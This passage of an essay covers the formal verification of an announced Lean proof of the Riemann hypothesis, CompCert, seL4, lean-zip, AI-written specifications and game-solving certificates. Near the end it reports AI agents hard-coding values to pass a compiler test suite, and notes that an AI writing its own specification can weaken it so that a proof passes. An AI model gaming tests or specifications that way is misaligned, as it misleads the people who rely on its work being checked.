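The challenge for Alpöge's proof contained five statements, about twenty lines in all. Sutherland's exported copy had the same digital fingerprint as the one a community repository published, so both groups were checking the same statements. Breitner's verified checker, con-leche, has its own comparison mode, written separately from comparator. Both tools confirmed that the solution proves the statements in the challenge.

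All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Propext makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as a 12-hour clock does with 3 and 15. Classical.choice picks an element from any type that has one. A missing proof anywhere in the argument would have added a fourth axiom, sorryAx.

### Is the proof valid?

The proof might still have exploited a bug, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did in July. That attack needed code that runs while Lean processes a file, so the Lean and Mathlib communities ran checkers on an export of the proof that contains no executable code. The export is a 61.6-gigabyte text file that lists the definitions, statements and proof terms.

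A malicious program among Alpöge's files could have tampered with the export while Lean was writing it, but this would not have helped an invalid proof pass, because the checkers verify whatever the file contains. Maier also reports that a build in a sandbox without network access produced exactly the same file.

By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland had recorded these results:

| Checker | Input | Result |
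|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted 175,182, then the other five with a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Export | Declined |
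| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Files from Lean 4.33.1 | Could not read the older core library |
| Lean's default and paranoid kernels | Export | Still running |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined because the proof uses one type they did not support, whose values can contain functions that return more values of the same type. Sutherland notes in the log that this is "not a rejection". A checker rejects a proof when it finds a step that its rules don't allow, which is a reason to doubt the proof. When it declines, it has not judged the step, so declining is not evidence for or against the proof.

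The five timeouts in lean4lean were also harmless. The program stops a calculation after a set number of steps, and five files contained calculations that needed more. Raising the limit let them finish without changing the program's rules, so these acceptances count as much as the others.

The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that the kernel's runs on the export were still unfinished the next morning. The communities may have meant the check of the compiled files. The discrepancy hardly affects the verdict, because by then nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron had all accepted the proof, and the last two have soundness proofs.

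### A proof 150 times shorter

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Molnár counts 112,827 lines in its compact edition, about 76,000 of them code, compared with 17,374,215 in the original.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports checks of both versions. On 21 November the original passed four checks: it compiled, it used only the standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. Rubinstein then ran comparator on the compact edition, and after five hours all six of its kernels had accepted the proof. The University of Waterloo's computers don't allow comparator's sandbox, so Rubinstein ran it without one, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

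The shorter proof also needs less hardware. Molnár repeated the whole comparator check in 3 hours and 47 minutes on a single workstation, using eight of its twenty processor cores. Using an already compiled copy of the theorem takes even less hardware. Molnár imported one on a laptop with 14 gigabytes of memory and derived the Riemann hypothesis from it in 28 seconds.

The original and the rewrite build on different versions of Mathlib. Their statement files are identical, but some lower-level definitions changed between the versions, and Sutherland, quoted in Artificial Wasteland, had not formally checked that the two sets of definitions are equivalent. The two proofs could in principle concern slightly different functions. That seems very unlikely, and Artificial Wasteland's 32 test theorems about the statements hold in both versions.

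### A condition that is always true

J. L. Nielsen, who had disputed OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture in August, also called Alpöge's proof invalid. Nielsen traced the final theorem back through the code and found a condition whose name suggests a geometric property but which is defined as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the code proves only the tautology that the Riemann hypothesis equals the Riemann hypothesis.

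In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) tested the objection by building the original release and tracing everything that the final theorem mentions, directly or indirectly. The build took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. The trace found 1,478,219 items, including the always-true condition but not a stricter version that the code also defines, so Nielsen had read the code correctly.

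But Nielsen's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a theorem has the form "if C, then P". If C is impossible, the theorem is empty, like the earlier claim about a third of n. If C is always true, P follows. In any case, Alpöge's final theorem has no conditions left. It also isn't the statement that the hypothesis equals itself. That would be a different theorem, with a one-word proof that works for any statement, true or false, and comparator would not have matched it with the challenge.

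Schiller gives the example of a record about a number n that contains a proof of "True" and a proof that n = 2 + 3. Such a record for 5 proves that 5 = 2 + 3. The proof of "True" adds nothing, but it doesn't invalidate the other proof. In Alpöge's code, the always-true condition is also stored in a record with another entry. Schiller found that the proof creates the condition, stores it and passes it along, but found no step that uses information from it, although a later step does use the other entry.

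Nielsen also objected that the proof defines an intermediate quantity, a "height", by an explicit formula instead of deriving it from independent geometry. Schiller answers with a familiar inequality. Let H = (x² + y²)/2. Since (x − y)² is never negative, xy ≤ H, and doubling both sides gives 2xy ≤ x² + y². H has no independent meaning and is defined only to make the argument work, but the argument is still valid.

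Schiller traced only one of the three constructions that Nielsen criticised, and did not test whether the proof would hold without the trivial condition. If the geometric conditions are as weak as they look, whatever forces the zeros onto the line must be elsewhere among the 1.48 million items, and Schiller did not find it. Schiller describes the proof as accepted by Lean's kernel but "not understood".

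### Proof as a social process

Some computer scientists have long doubted that a proof nobody understands is worth much. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because their colleagues read, criticise, simplify, teach and use its proof. They thought formal proofs of programs could never go through this process because nobody would want to read them.

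In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restate the argument as three objections, concerning specification, regress and utility. They are criticizing OpenAI's October release, but all three objections are also relevant to Alpöge's proof.

On specification, DeMillo and Lipton argue that definitions need human scrutiny as much as proofs do. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 seemed to hold for every solid with flat faces. But a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to settle which solids the formula applied to. The history of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis supports their argument. Lean compiled the version without s ≠ 1, and two mathematicians noticed the risk while talking after a post on Twitter. But mathematicians had finished scrutinizing the statement before the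 proof arrived. The conjecture was 167 years old, and number theorists had already examined the formal version.

Regress is the problem that someone must check the checker, then the compiler that built it, and so on. The Collatz episode, which DeMillo and Lipton point to, is a good reason not to rely on only one or two programs, and the people who checked Alpöge's proof did not rely on so few. DeMillo and Lipton also include the AI model's chain of reasoning among the things a reader must trust. That is a mistake, because the model is the generator, which nobody needs to trust.

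Human readers have a regress problem too. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recalls that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publication. It had survived because nobody checks the hardest technical arguments of an author they trust. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had no formal certificate. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Finding none would not have shown that all 940 pages were right.

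The hardest objection to answer is about utility. DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof would be, even if the statement and the checker were perfect. In their view, such a proof conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and a graduate student learns no technique from it to apply elsewhere.

That bit can still be very useful, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization. One is a fast test for primes that Gary Miller published in 1976. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalized hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every composite number n fails the test for at least one base below 2(log n)². For a 130-digit number, like the factors of RSA-260, this means trying at most about 180,000 bases. Before November 2026, passing for all of them proved that a number was prime only if the hypothesis was true.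 Now it proves that the number is prime without that assumption, and nobody has to understand Alpöge's argument to use the test.

A failed check can also show an author what is missing from a proof. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a proof that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee suspected a hidden mistake, declined to look for it and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean. While working on the last step, Fukui had to write out a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and saw that the manuscript didn't prove it.

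### Finding the ideas

DeMillo and Lipton are right that certifying a proof does not explain it. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain this proof from beginning to end. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to hold up but thought it would take years to distil its ideas.

Unlike earlier mathematicians faced with a difficult new proof, readers already know that the theorem is true, so they can concentrate on why. They still have to watch for errors when they write up the proof themselves, because Lean has not checked those versions.

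*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest shows that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a bound throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. It relies on long chains of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. The second stage uses analysis to show that a zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict this bound. The third uses the functional equation, which pairs each non-trivial zero s with a zero at 1 − s. A zero with real part below 1/2 would therefore have a partner with real part above 1/2, which the second stage rules out.

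Rubinstein has drafted a more detailed account with help from three AI systems. It covers only the zeta function and runs to 265 pages in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses. The draft does not fully prove any of the thirteen, so it explains the structure of the argument but not yet why the main inequality holds.

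## CompCert and seL4: programs proved correct and what the proofs leave out

Before anyone can prove a new program correct, someone must write a *specification*, a formal description of what the program is supposed to do. Mathematicians had long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant when Alpöge's proof arrived, but there is no such prior agreement about what a new program should do.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, with no number followed by a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The proof takes one line, and a sound checker will accept it. Adding requirements helps only if they are the right ones, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

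| Requirements | An output they allow |
|---|---|
| In order | the empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, a rearrangement of the input | 1, 3, 3 |

A rearrangement contains each value exactly as often as the input does. With that requirement, every list of numbers has only one permitted output. The specification still does not limit running time, so a program could meet it by trying every possible order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders.

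Running the empty-list program once would have exposed it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) suggests another safeguard, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, that program could repeatedly take out the smallest remaining number. The proof would have to show that the fast program always returns the same list as the slow one.

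### CompCert

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a program can fail even though someone has proved its source code correct. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C programming language, developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, with a correctness proof in Coq. CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the theorem in roughly this form:

If the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program C without reporting an error, then the observable behaviour of C is one of the possible observable behaviours of S.

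Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or fails. The theorem allows for several behaviours because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For instance, if a program adds the results of two functions that each print a word, the compiler may run either function first.

The theorem covers only observable behaviour, which excludes execution time and memory use. If the source program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the compiled program may do anything. The compiler may also refuse to compile a program. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that a compiler that rejected every program would be useless but would still count as verified. Only testing shows that CompCert does better than that. In Leroy's tests, its code ran about 7% slower than code from GCC, a widely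 used compiler, at GCC's first level of optimisation.

The proof described by Leroy took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. It relies on these assumptions:

- The formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are accurate.
- The unverified parts work correctly. These include the code that reads the source text, and the assembler and linker that produce the final executable file.
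- Coq correctly translates the compiler into the programming language OCaml, and OCaml's own compiler and runtime are correct.
- Coq accepts only valid proofs.

Leroy worries least about Coq and considers the formal descriptions perhaps the most delicate assumption. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) give an example in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. CompCert's descriptions of some operations omitted registers, the processor's small storage slots, that those operations overwrite. This seems to have done no harm, because CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that kept lasting data there and proved it correct, and the compiler would still have produced wrong code.

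Other errors were in unverified code. The verified part of CompCert produces a list of instructions, which a separate routine prints as text for the assembler. In one extended version of CompCert, that routine printed the instruction "nand" (not-and) as "and". The assembler reported no error because "and" is also a valid instruction.

In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah published the best-known test of CompCert. They used their tool Csmith to generate random C programs and compiled each one with several compilers. If the compiled versions of a program behaved differently, at least one compiler was wrong. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

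The researchers also found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but these were in its unverified front end. One affected a function that tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The answer should always be yes, but the code CompCert generated returned no because it compared the numbers as if they could not be negative, which treats −1 as 4,294,967,295 on a 32-bit processor.

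The researchers also found a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. Some instructions have only 16 bits for an offset, so the offset must be between −32,768 and 32,767, but the description left out this limit. CompCert therefore generated an instruction with the offset −44,432. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted.

In six years of processor time, Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisations, though it found bugs in the optimisations of every other compiler it tested. Random testing can't rule out errors, but the contrast is strong evidence that the proof helped prevent them. Leroy later extended the proof to some of the front-end code where Csmith had found bugs.

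The study also gives some evidence about whether independent checkers fail together. The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a test program. This is encouraging, but Csmith generates programs at random, whereas an attacker would look for a failure that two compilers share.

### Checking each translation

For some of CompCert's algorithms, Leroy's team replaced a correctness proof with *translation validation*, in which an unverified program does the translation and a checker tests each result.

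One such step assigns variables to registers. A processor has only a few registers, while a program can have any number of variables, so variables must share. Two variables can't share a register if the program still needs both of their values at the same time. Take this program:

1. Read a number and call it a.
2. Let b = a + 1.
3. Let c = a · b.
4. Print c.

After step 2 the program still needs both a and b, so they must be in different registers. If both were in register 1, step 2 would overwrite a, and for the input 5 the program would print 6 · 6 = 36 instead of 5 · 6 = 30. The program no longer needs a when it stores c, so c can reuse a's register.

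To assign variables to registers, CompCert builds a graph with a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that can't share a register. It then needs to colour the vertices, using one colour per register, so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Finding a colouring with few colours is hard in general, but checking one only requires looking at each edge. Unverified OCaml code finds the colouring, and a checker proved correct in Coq tests it. If the test fails, compilation stops.

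The colouring is a certificate, and the code that found it is an untrusted generator. But the checker is sound only if the graph has all the necessary edges. Without the edge between a and b, the checker would accept the faulty assignment. Leroy's team therefore also proved in Coq that the graph has every necessary edge.

The same idea works for a whole compiler. If a checker is proved to accept only faithful translations, combining it with any unverified compiler gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler. The checker must reject some faithful translations, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

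### Programs that arrive with a proof

CompCert's theorem relates a compiled program to its source. Someone who downloads a program from a stranger may not have the source, and may only want to know that the program is safe to run. George Necula developed *proof-carrying code* for this situation in the 1990s. The recipient chooses a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the recipient's computer checks the proof against the instructions it received, so tampering in transit can't get an unsafe version accepted.

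Appel and colleagues built a system whose policy is that a program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes outside a given range of memory. They formalize this by describing the machine's state as the contents of its registers and memory, and defining which state follows each legal instruction. For example, adding registers 2 and 3 into register 1 leads to a state in which register 1 contains the sum and everything else is unchanged. An illegal instruction, or one that reads forbidden memory, has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

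A program that loops forever or gives wrong answers still counts as safe under this definition, so a supplier can prove safety without proving that the program does anything useful.

Proof-carrying code also has a trade-off between proof size and the size of the trusted base. Wu, Appel and Stump report in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* that Necula's later proofs were about an eighth the size of the program, not counting a file of type information that they think should count as part of the proof. Necula's checker had about 26,000 trusted lines, including the rules for deciding which programs are safe. Other researchers found that one of the rules in SpecialJ, a proof-carrying code system for Java, was unsound and could have let an unsafe program through.

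Appel and colleagues derived such rules from the description of the processor instead of trusting them. This reduced the trusted base to about a tenth the size of Necula's, but a proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program. Wu and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the supplier first sends the rules with proofs that they are sound. The checker verifies those proofs once and can then use the rules to check short certificates. This added only 244 lines to the trusted base.

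### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that its C code *refines* an abstract specification, meaning that everything the code can do is something the specification allows. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, and the code always picks the one that has waited longest. The code refines the specification because its choice is always a permitted one. It would not if it sometimes picked a program that wasn't ready.

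Further proofs cover security, including integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program can't learn information without permission). These proofs cover particular processors and settings, and the developers are still adding more. Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August.

The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Using CompCert would still leave a gap, according to Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, whom Monniaux and Boulmé quote. CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and the two might interpret C differently. Instead, Heiser (2026) describes a separate set of tools that uses translation validation to prove that the compiled kernel matches the meaning of C used in the Isabelle proof. These tools include the solver Z3, which gave Philipp a wrong "unsatisfiable" for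 a formula about sets. seL4's developers acknowledge that Z3 provides less assurance than Isabelle.

They also publish the remaining assumptions, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Area | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 hand-written lines on Arm are correct. |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. |
| Caches and address tables | The kernel manages these memory aids correctly, and they don't affect its behaviour. |
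| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it in a correct initial state. |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory access to behave normally. |
| Devices | No device that can access memory directly overwrites the kernel. |
| Hidden channels | Secrets leak only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing. |

The developers know that the last assumption is false. A program might learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and the confidentiality proof doesn't rule this out.

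According to seL4's website, nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, defects turned up in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. The project has an interest in making this claim, but its release notes are consistent with it. One crash bug was present from version 4.0.0 to version 13.0.0, but according to the notes it affected only unverified configurations on x86 processors. The July 2026 notes for version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026) report a possible crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, which is part of the hardware management that the proofs assume is correct.

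Those notes also report that work on new proofs uncovered several other bugs, so attempting a proof can improve a program before the proof is finished. The developers still test verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes what they intended.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

seL4 might be unusual, since its developers have maintained it for so long. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three newer systems with correctness proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three were distributed systems, in which several computers exchange messages to do a job together. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca's team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the file system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols that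 the computers used to coordinate.

Some of the bugs in these verified systems crashed servers or returned wrong results. The study found that most of the bugs arose where verified code interacted with unverified code, and a testing tool that focused on these places could find 13 of the 16 automatically.

People can disagree about whether an error in a specification counts as a bug in verified code. In February 2026 CE Labs, which develops the cryptography library libcrux, wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption method, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. This is one side's account of an acrimonious argument. But if it is right about the specification, the distinction between specification and code would matter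 little to users, because code that follows a wrong specification reproduces its errors.

### lean-zip

Proofs like those for CompCert and seL4 took experts years. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests and came with proofs. De Moura presents this as its main theorem:

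For any data smaller than one gigabyte, and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

The size limit came from how Claude constructed the proof. A newer version of the theorem, in June slides from Lean (2026), lets the caller choose the limit.

This theorem has a gap much like the one in the sorting example. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. The theorem also doesn't cover files compressed by other programs. lean-zip has further proofs about its parts, but the tests inherited from zlib remain important evidence that it works with existing files.

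Kiran Gopinathan found the runtime bug in April while testing this library, lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and asked Claude to look for flaws. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

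Lean's runtime had a bug in how it allocated memory. To store n bytes, it requested n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit computer, numbers wrap around to zero after 2^64 − 1. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read an enormous amount of data into them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and any program that read data in this way could be exposed.

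The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no proofs. It read the size listed in the file and tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number. A small file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. A specification could have required the program to compare the listed size with the file's real size, but nobody had written one.

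### When AI writes the specification too

In 2025 the benchmark Verina tested language models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model in its initial results, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, but its specification was neither too weak nor too strong on only 51.0% of them. It completed a proof for just 3.6%, with one attempt per task.

seL4's developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, but that figure is long out of date. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean as an experiment. Several AI models could prove four properties of its decoding table, each in about 20 minutes.

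One of the four detailed properties is that, for every symbol in use and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there. But all four apply only when the function returns a table, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy them, like Leroy's hypothetical compiler that rejects every program. The author's tests against three sample tables in the published standard rule this out.

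By October, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). As with proof-carrying code, the proofs are about the compiled program, so an error in the compiler can't invalidate them. A library can have the proved security properties and still give wrong answers.

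*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover everything a Linux program on an x86 processor does from start to finish, including the standard C library built into the program. Such a proof leaves less room for bugs in a shim, but it still depends on accurate models of the processor and Linux.

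Ordinary applications are harder to cover with proofs. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a website for which Claude wrote almost all the code. Only a few parts have proofs, so the reliability of the rest depends on its tests. Lean also can't check the C libraries that the site uses for its database and passwords.

De Moura argues that AI-written software needs proofs because a program can be built to pass its tests. His example is a C compiler, written by AI agents, that contained fixed values chosen to satisfy the test suite. "A proof cannot be gamed", he writes, because it covers every input. That is true only when the specification is fixed in advance. An AI system that also writes the specification can make its task easier by weakening the specification, deliberately or not, and the proof checker will still accept the proof. People still have to read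 the specification, or at least write tests that a trivial program would fail.

An AI-written specification can be useful even without a proof. An agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote and refined specifications in C for pKVM, Android's hypervisor (software that separates the operating systems running on one device), and used them to look for bugs. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) reports four serious, previously unknown bugs, including some that could leak or corrupt memory. Developers can confirm such a bug in the hypervisor's own code, even if the specification that led to it has mistakes elsewhere.

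## The best move in chess: a claim whose certificate is too long to write

Chess has a much clearer specification than most software, because its rules fit in a short handbook. But a claim such as "this move wins", meaning that White can reach checkmate whatever Black does, usually has no certificate short enough to write out.

### Strategy trees

Some winning moves do have short certificates. Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and White moves the king to c6. The queen covers b7, c7 and d7, so Black has two legal moves:

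- If the black king goes to b8, the queen mates on b7.
- If it goes to d8, the queen mates on d7.

The certificate for a forced mate is a *strategy tree*, with one move for White at each of White's turns and a branch for every legal move at each of Black's. The checker needs only the rules of chess, but it must confirm that no legal reply is missing, since a missing one might save Black. Even if Black had 35 replies, the tree for a mate in two would fit on a page.

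Longer wins are another matter. A player typically has about 35 legal moves. If Black has 40 turns before the game ends, the number of branches is

35^40 ≈ 10^(40 × 1.544) ≈ 10^62.

White's turns add no branches, because the tree needs only one move for each. At one byte per branch, the tree would be about 3 × 10^47 times the size of the 200-terabyte log for the Pythagorean problem.

A table with one entry per position would be shorter than the tree, because many branches reach the same position, but it would still be far too large to store. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) puts the number of chess positions between 10^40 and 10^50.

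A win can also be proved without the tree. In the board game Hex, players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides, and a draw is impossible. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. The extra stone never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy. This short argument covers boards of every size, but it doesn't identify a winning move. It also fails in chess, where having to move can be a disadvantage.

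For simple chess endgames, a general rule for choosing moves can replace the tree. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes how to prove such a rule correct by showing that certain facts stay true after each move and that play must end. Nobody knows such a rule for the whole game.

### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues proved that it is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Proving a draw requires a non-losing strategy for each side.

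Starting from positions with one piece, they built endgame tables that give the result of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces. They then searched forward from the opening until every line they needed reached one of those positions. Storing the whole tree would have taken many tens of terabytes, so they kept only the top, about ten million positions. When a user follows a line past the stored part, a program recalculates the rest, which takes about two minutes per search. A reader therefore has to trust that program and the endgame tables.

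Schaeffer and colleagues ran consistency checks on all their results, and some of the calculations were independently confirmed. Hurd and Haworth report in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that comparing the team's checkers tables with someone else's revealed errors in both, and that the team also ran into compiler and hardware faults. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a wrong result 40 turns into the game would almost certainly not change the final answer. That is reasonable for an isolated fault, but a bug could give wrong results for many positions at once.

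*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that Othello on the usual 8×8 board is also a draw. The proof needs the results of 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares. A modified version of the Othello program Edax computed these results by searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. Takizawa published the results and the code, but a reader who doesn't repeat the searches has to trust Edax and the computers. Most of the computers had error-correcting memory, which protects against random faults but not against a bug in Edax.

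At the speed Takizawa reports, repeating one search would take about half a minute on average on one 3 GHz processor core, but repeating all 1.5 billion would take about 1,300 years. A reader could instead repeat a random sample. If one result in a thousand were wrong, a sample of 5,000 would include a wrong one more than 99% of the time. But if only one of the 1.5 billion were wrong, the chance of finding it would be about 1 in 300,000, and one wrong result can invalidate a proof.

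Playing perfectly can take much less data than proving that the play is perfect. For Othello on a 6×6 board, *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) presents a table of 97 million positions that a program can use to play. Checking the table takes another 42.9 billion positions, largely to show that the moves it leaves out are no better. The proportion varies by game, and in a similar experiment with Connect Four, the extra positions were fewer than half the number in the table.

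### Chess endgame tables

Programmers have solved chess for positions with few pieces. They start from checkmates and work backwards, first to positions where White can give mate, then to those where Black can't avoid reaching one of these, and so on. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof, 2018) announced tables for all 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces, compressed into 18.4 terabytes.

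There are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces as with seven. In February 2026 the chess site Lichess released tables for 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, those in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and a capture leaves seven pieces, which the older tables cover. Lichess' *Op1* gives the size of the new tables as 63 tebibytes and says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

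A separate program can check a finished table by comparing each entry with the entries for the positions one move later. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) reports such a check for three other board games. The entries for wins need to include the number of moves left. Suppose a table said only "White wins" for every position with just the two kings. Every move would lead to a position with the same label, so the entries would agree, although all these positions are draws. If the number has to fall with each move, the false table fails the check, because the count can reach zero only at a checkmate.

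As with Lean's checkers, shared code is a weakness here. Hurd and Haworth note that the verifier for Eugene Nalimov's widely used chess tables shared 80% of its code with the generator, though nobody had found an error in those tables. Another generator had a bug that affected seven four-piece tables and 35 five-piece ones.

*Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (Hurd, 2005) removes most of this risk for four-piece endgames without pawns. Hurd wrote the laws of chess in the proof assistant HOL4 and proved that the tables follow from them. The central definition has two parts:

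- With White to move, White wins within n moves if some move leads to a position that White wins within n moves with Black to move.
- With Black to move, White wins within n + 1 moves if Black has a legal move and every such move leads to a position that White wins within n.

Without the words "has a legal move", stalemate would count as a win for White, because Black would have no move that could violate the condition. A reader still has to trust HOL4, the definitions and the program Hurd used to handle large sets of positions.

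A table's results also depend on which rules it assumes. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes an eight-piece position that takes 584 moves to win, but only if the players ignore the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

### Why short certificates are unlikely

Complexity theory deals with how work grows with input size, so it doesn't apply to a single 8×8 board. Theorists instead study games on n×n boards.

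If a game's length is at most polynomial in n, the question of who wins belongs to PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. The program goes through the possible games one at a time and remembers only the current line of play. This can take exponential time.

The standard PSPACE problem is to decide whether a formula with quantifiers, such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which …", is true. Each variable is either true or false. The problem is effectively a game in which one player chooses x and z, trying to make the formula true, and the other chooses y, trying to make it false. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning that every problem in PSPACE translates into it efficiently. If every true formula had a short certificate, NP would equal PSPACE, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

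Without a rule like the 50-move rule, games on an n×n chessboard can last exponentially long. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins is complete for EXPTIME, the class of questions that a program can answer in exponential time. EXPTIME is larger than P, so no polynomial-time program can solve this version of chess, even if P equals NP. Short certificates for all its winning positions would make NP equal EXPTIME, which seems even less likely than NP equalling PSPACE.

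### Replacing the certificate with random questions

A checker can sometimes do without a written certificate by questioning the generator, which theorists call the *prover* in this setting. In such an *interactive proof*, the checker chooses its questions at random, and if the claim is false, the checker will almost certainly detect this from the prover's answers.

A central example is the *sum-check protocol* of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, which confirms the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs of 0s and 1s. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes how, in each round, the prover sends a one-variable polynomial and the checker replies with a random number.

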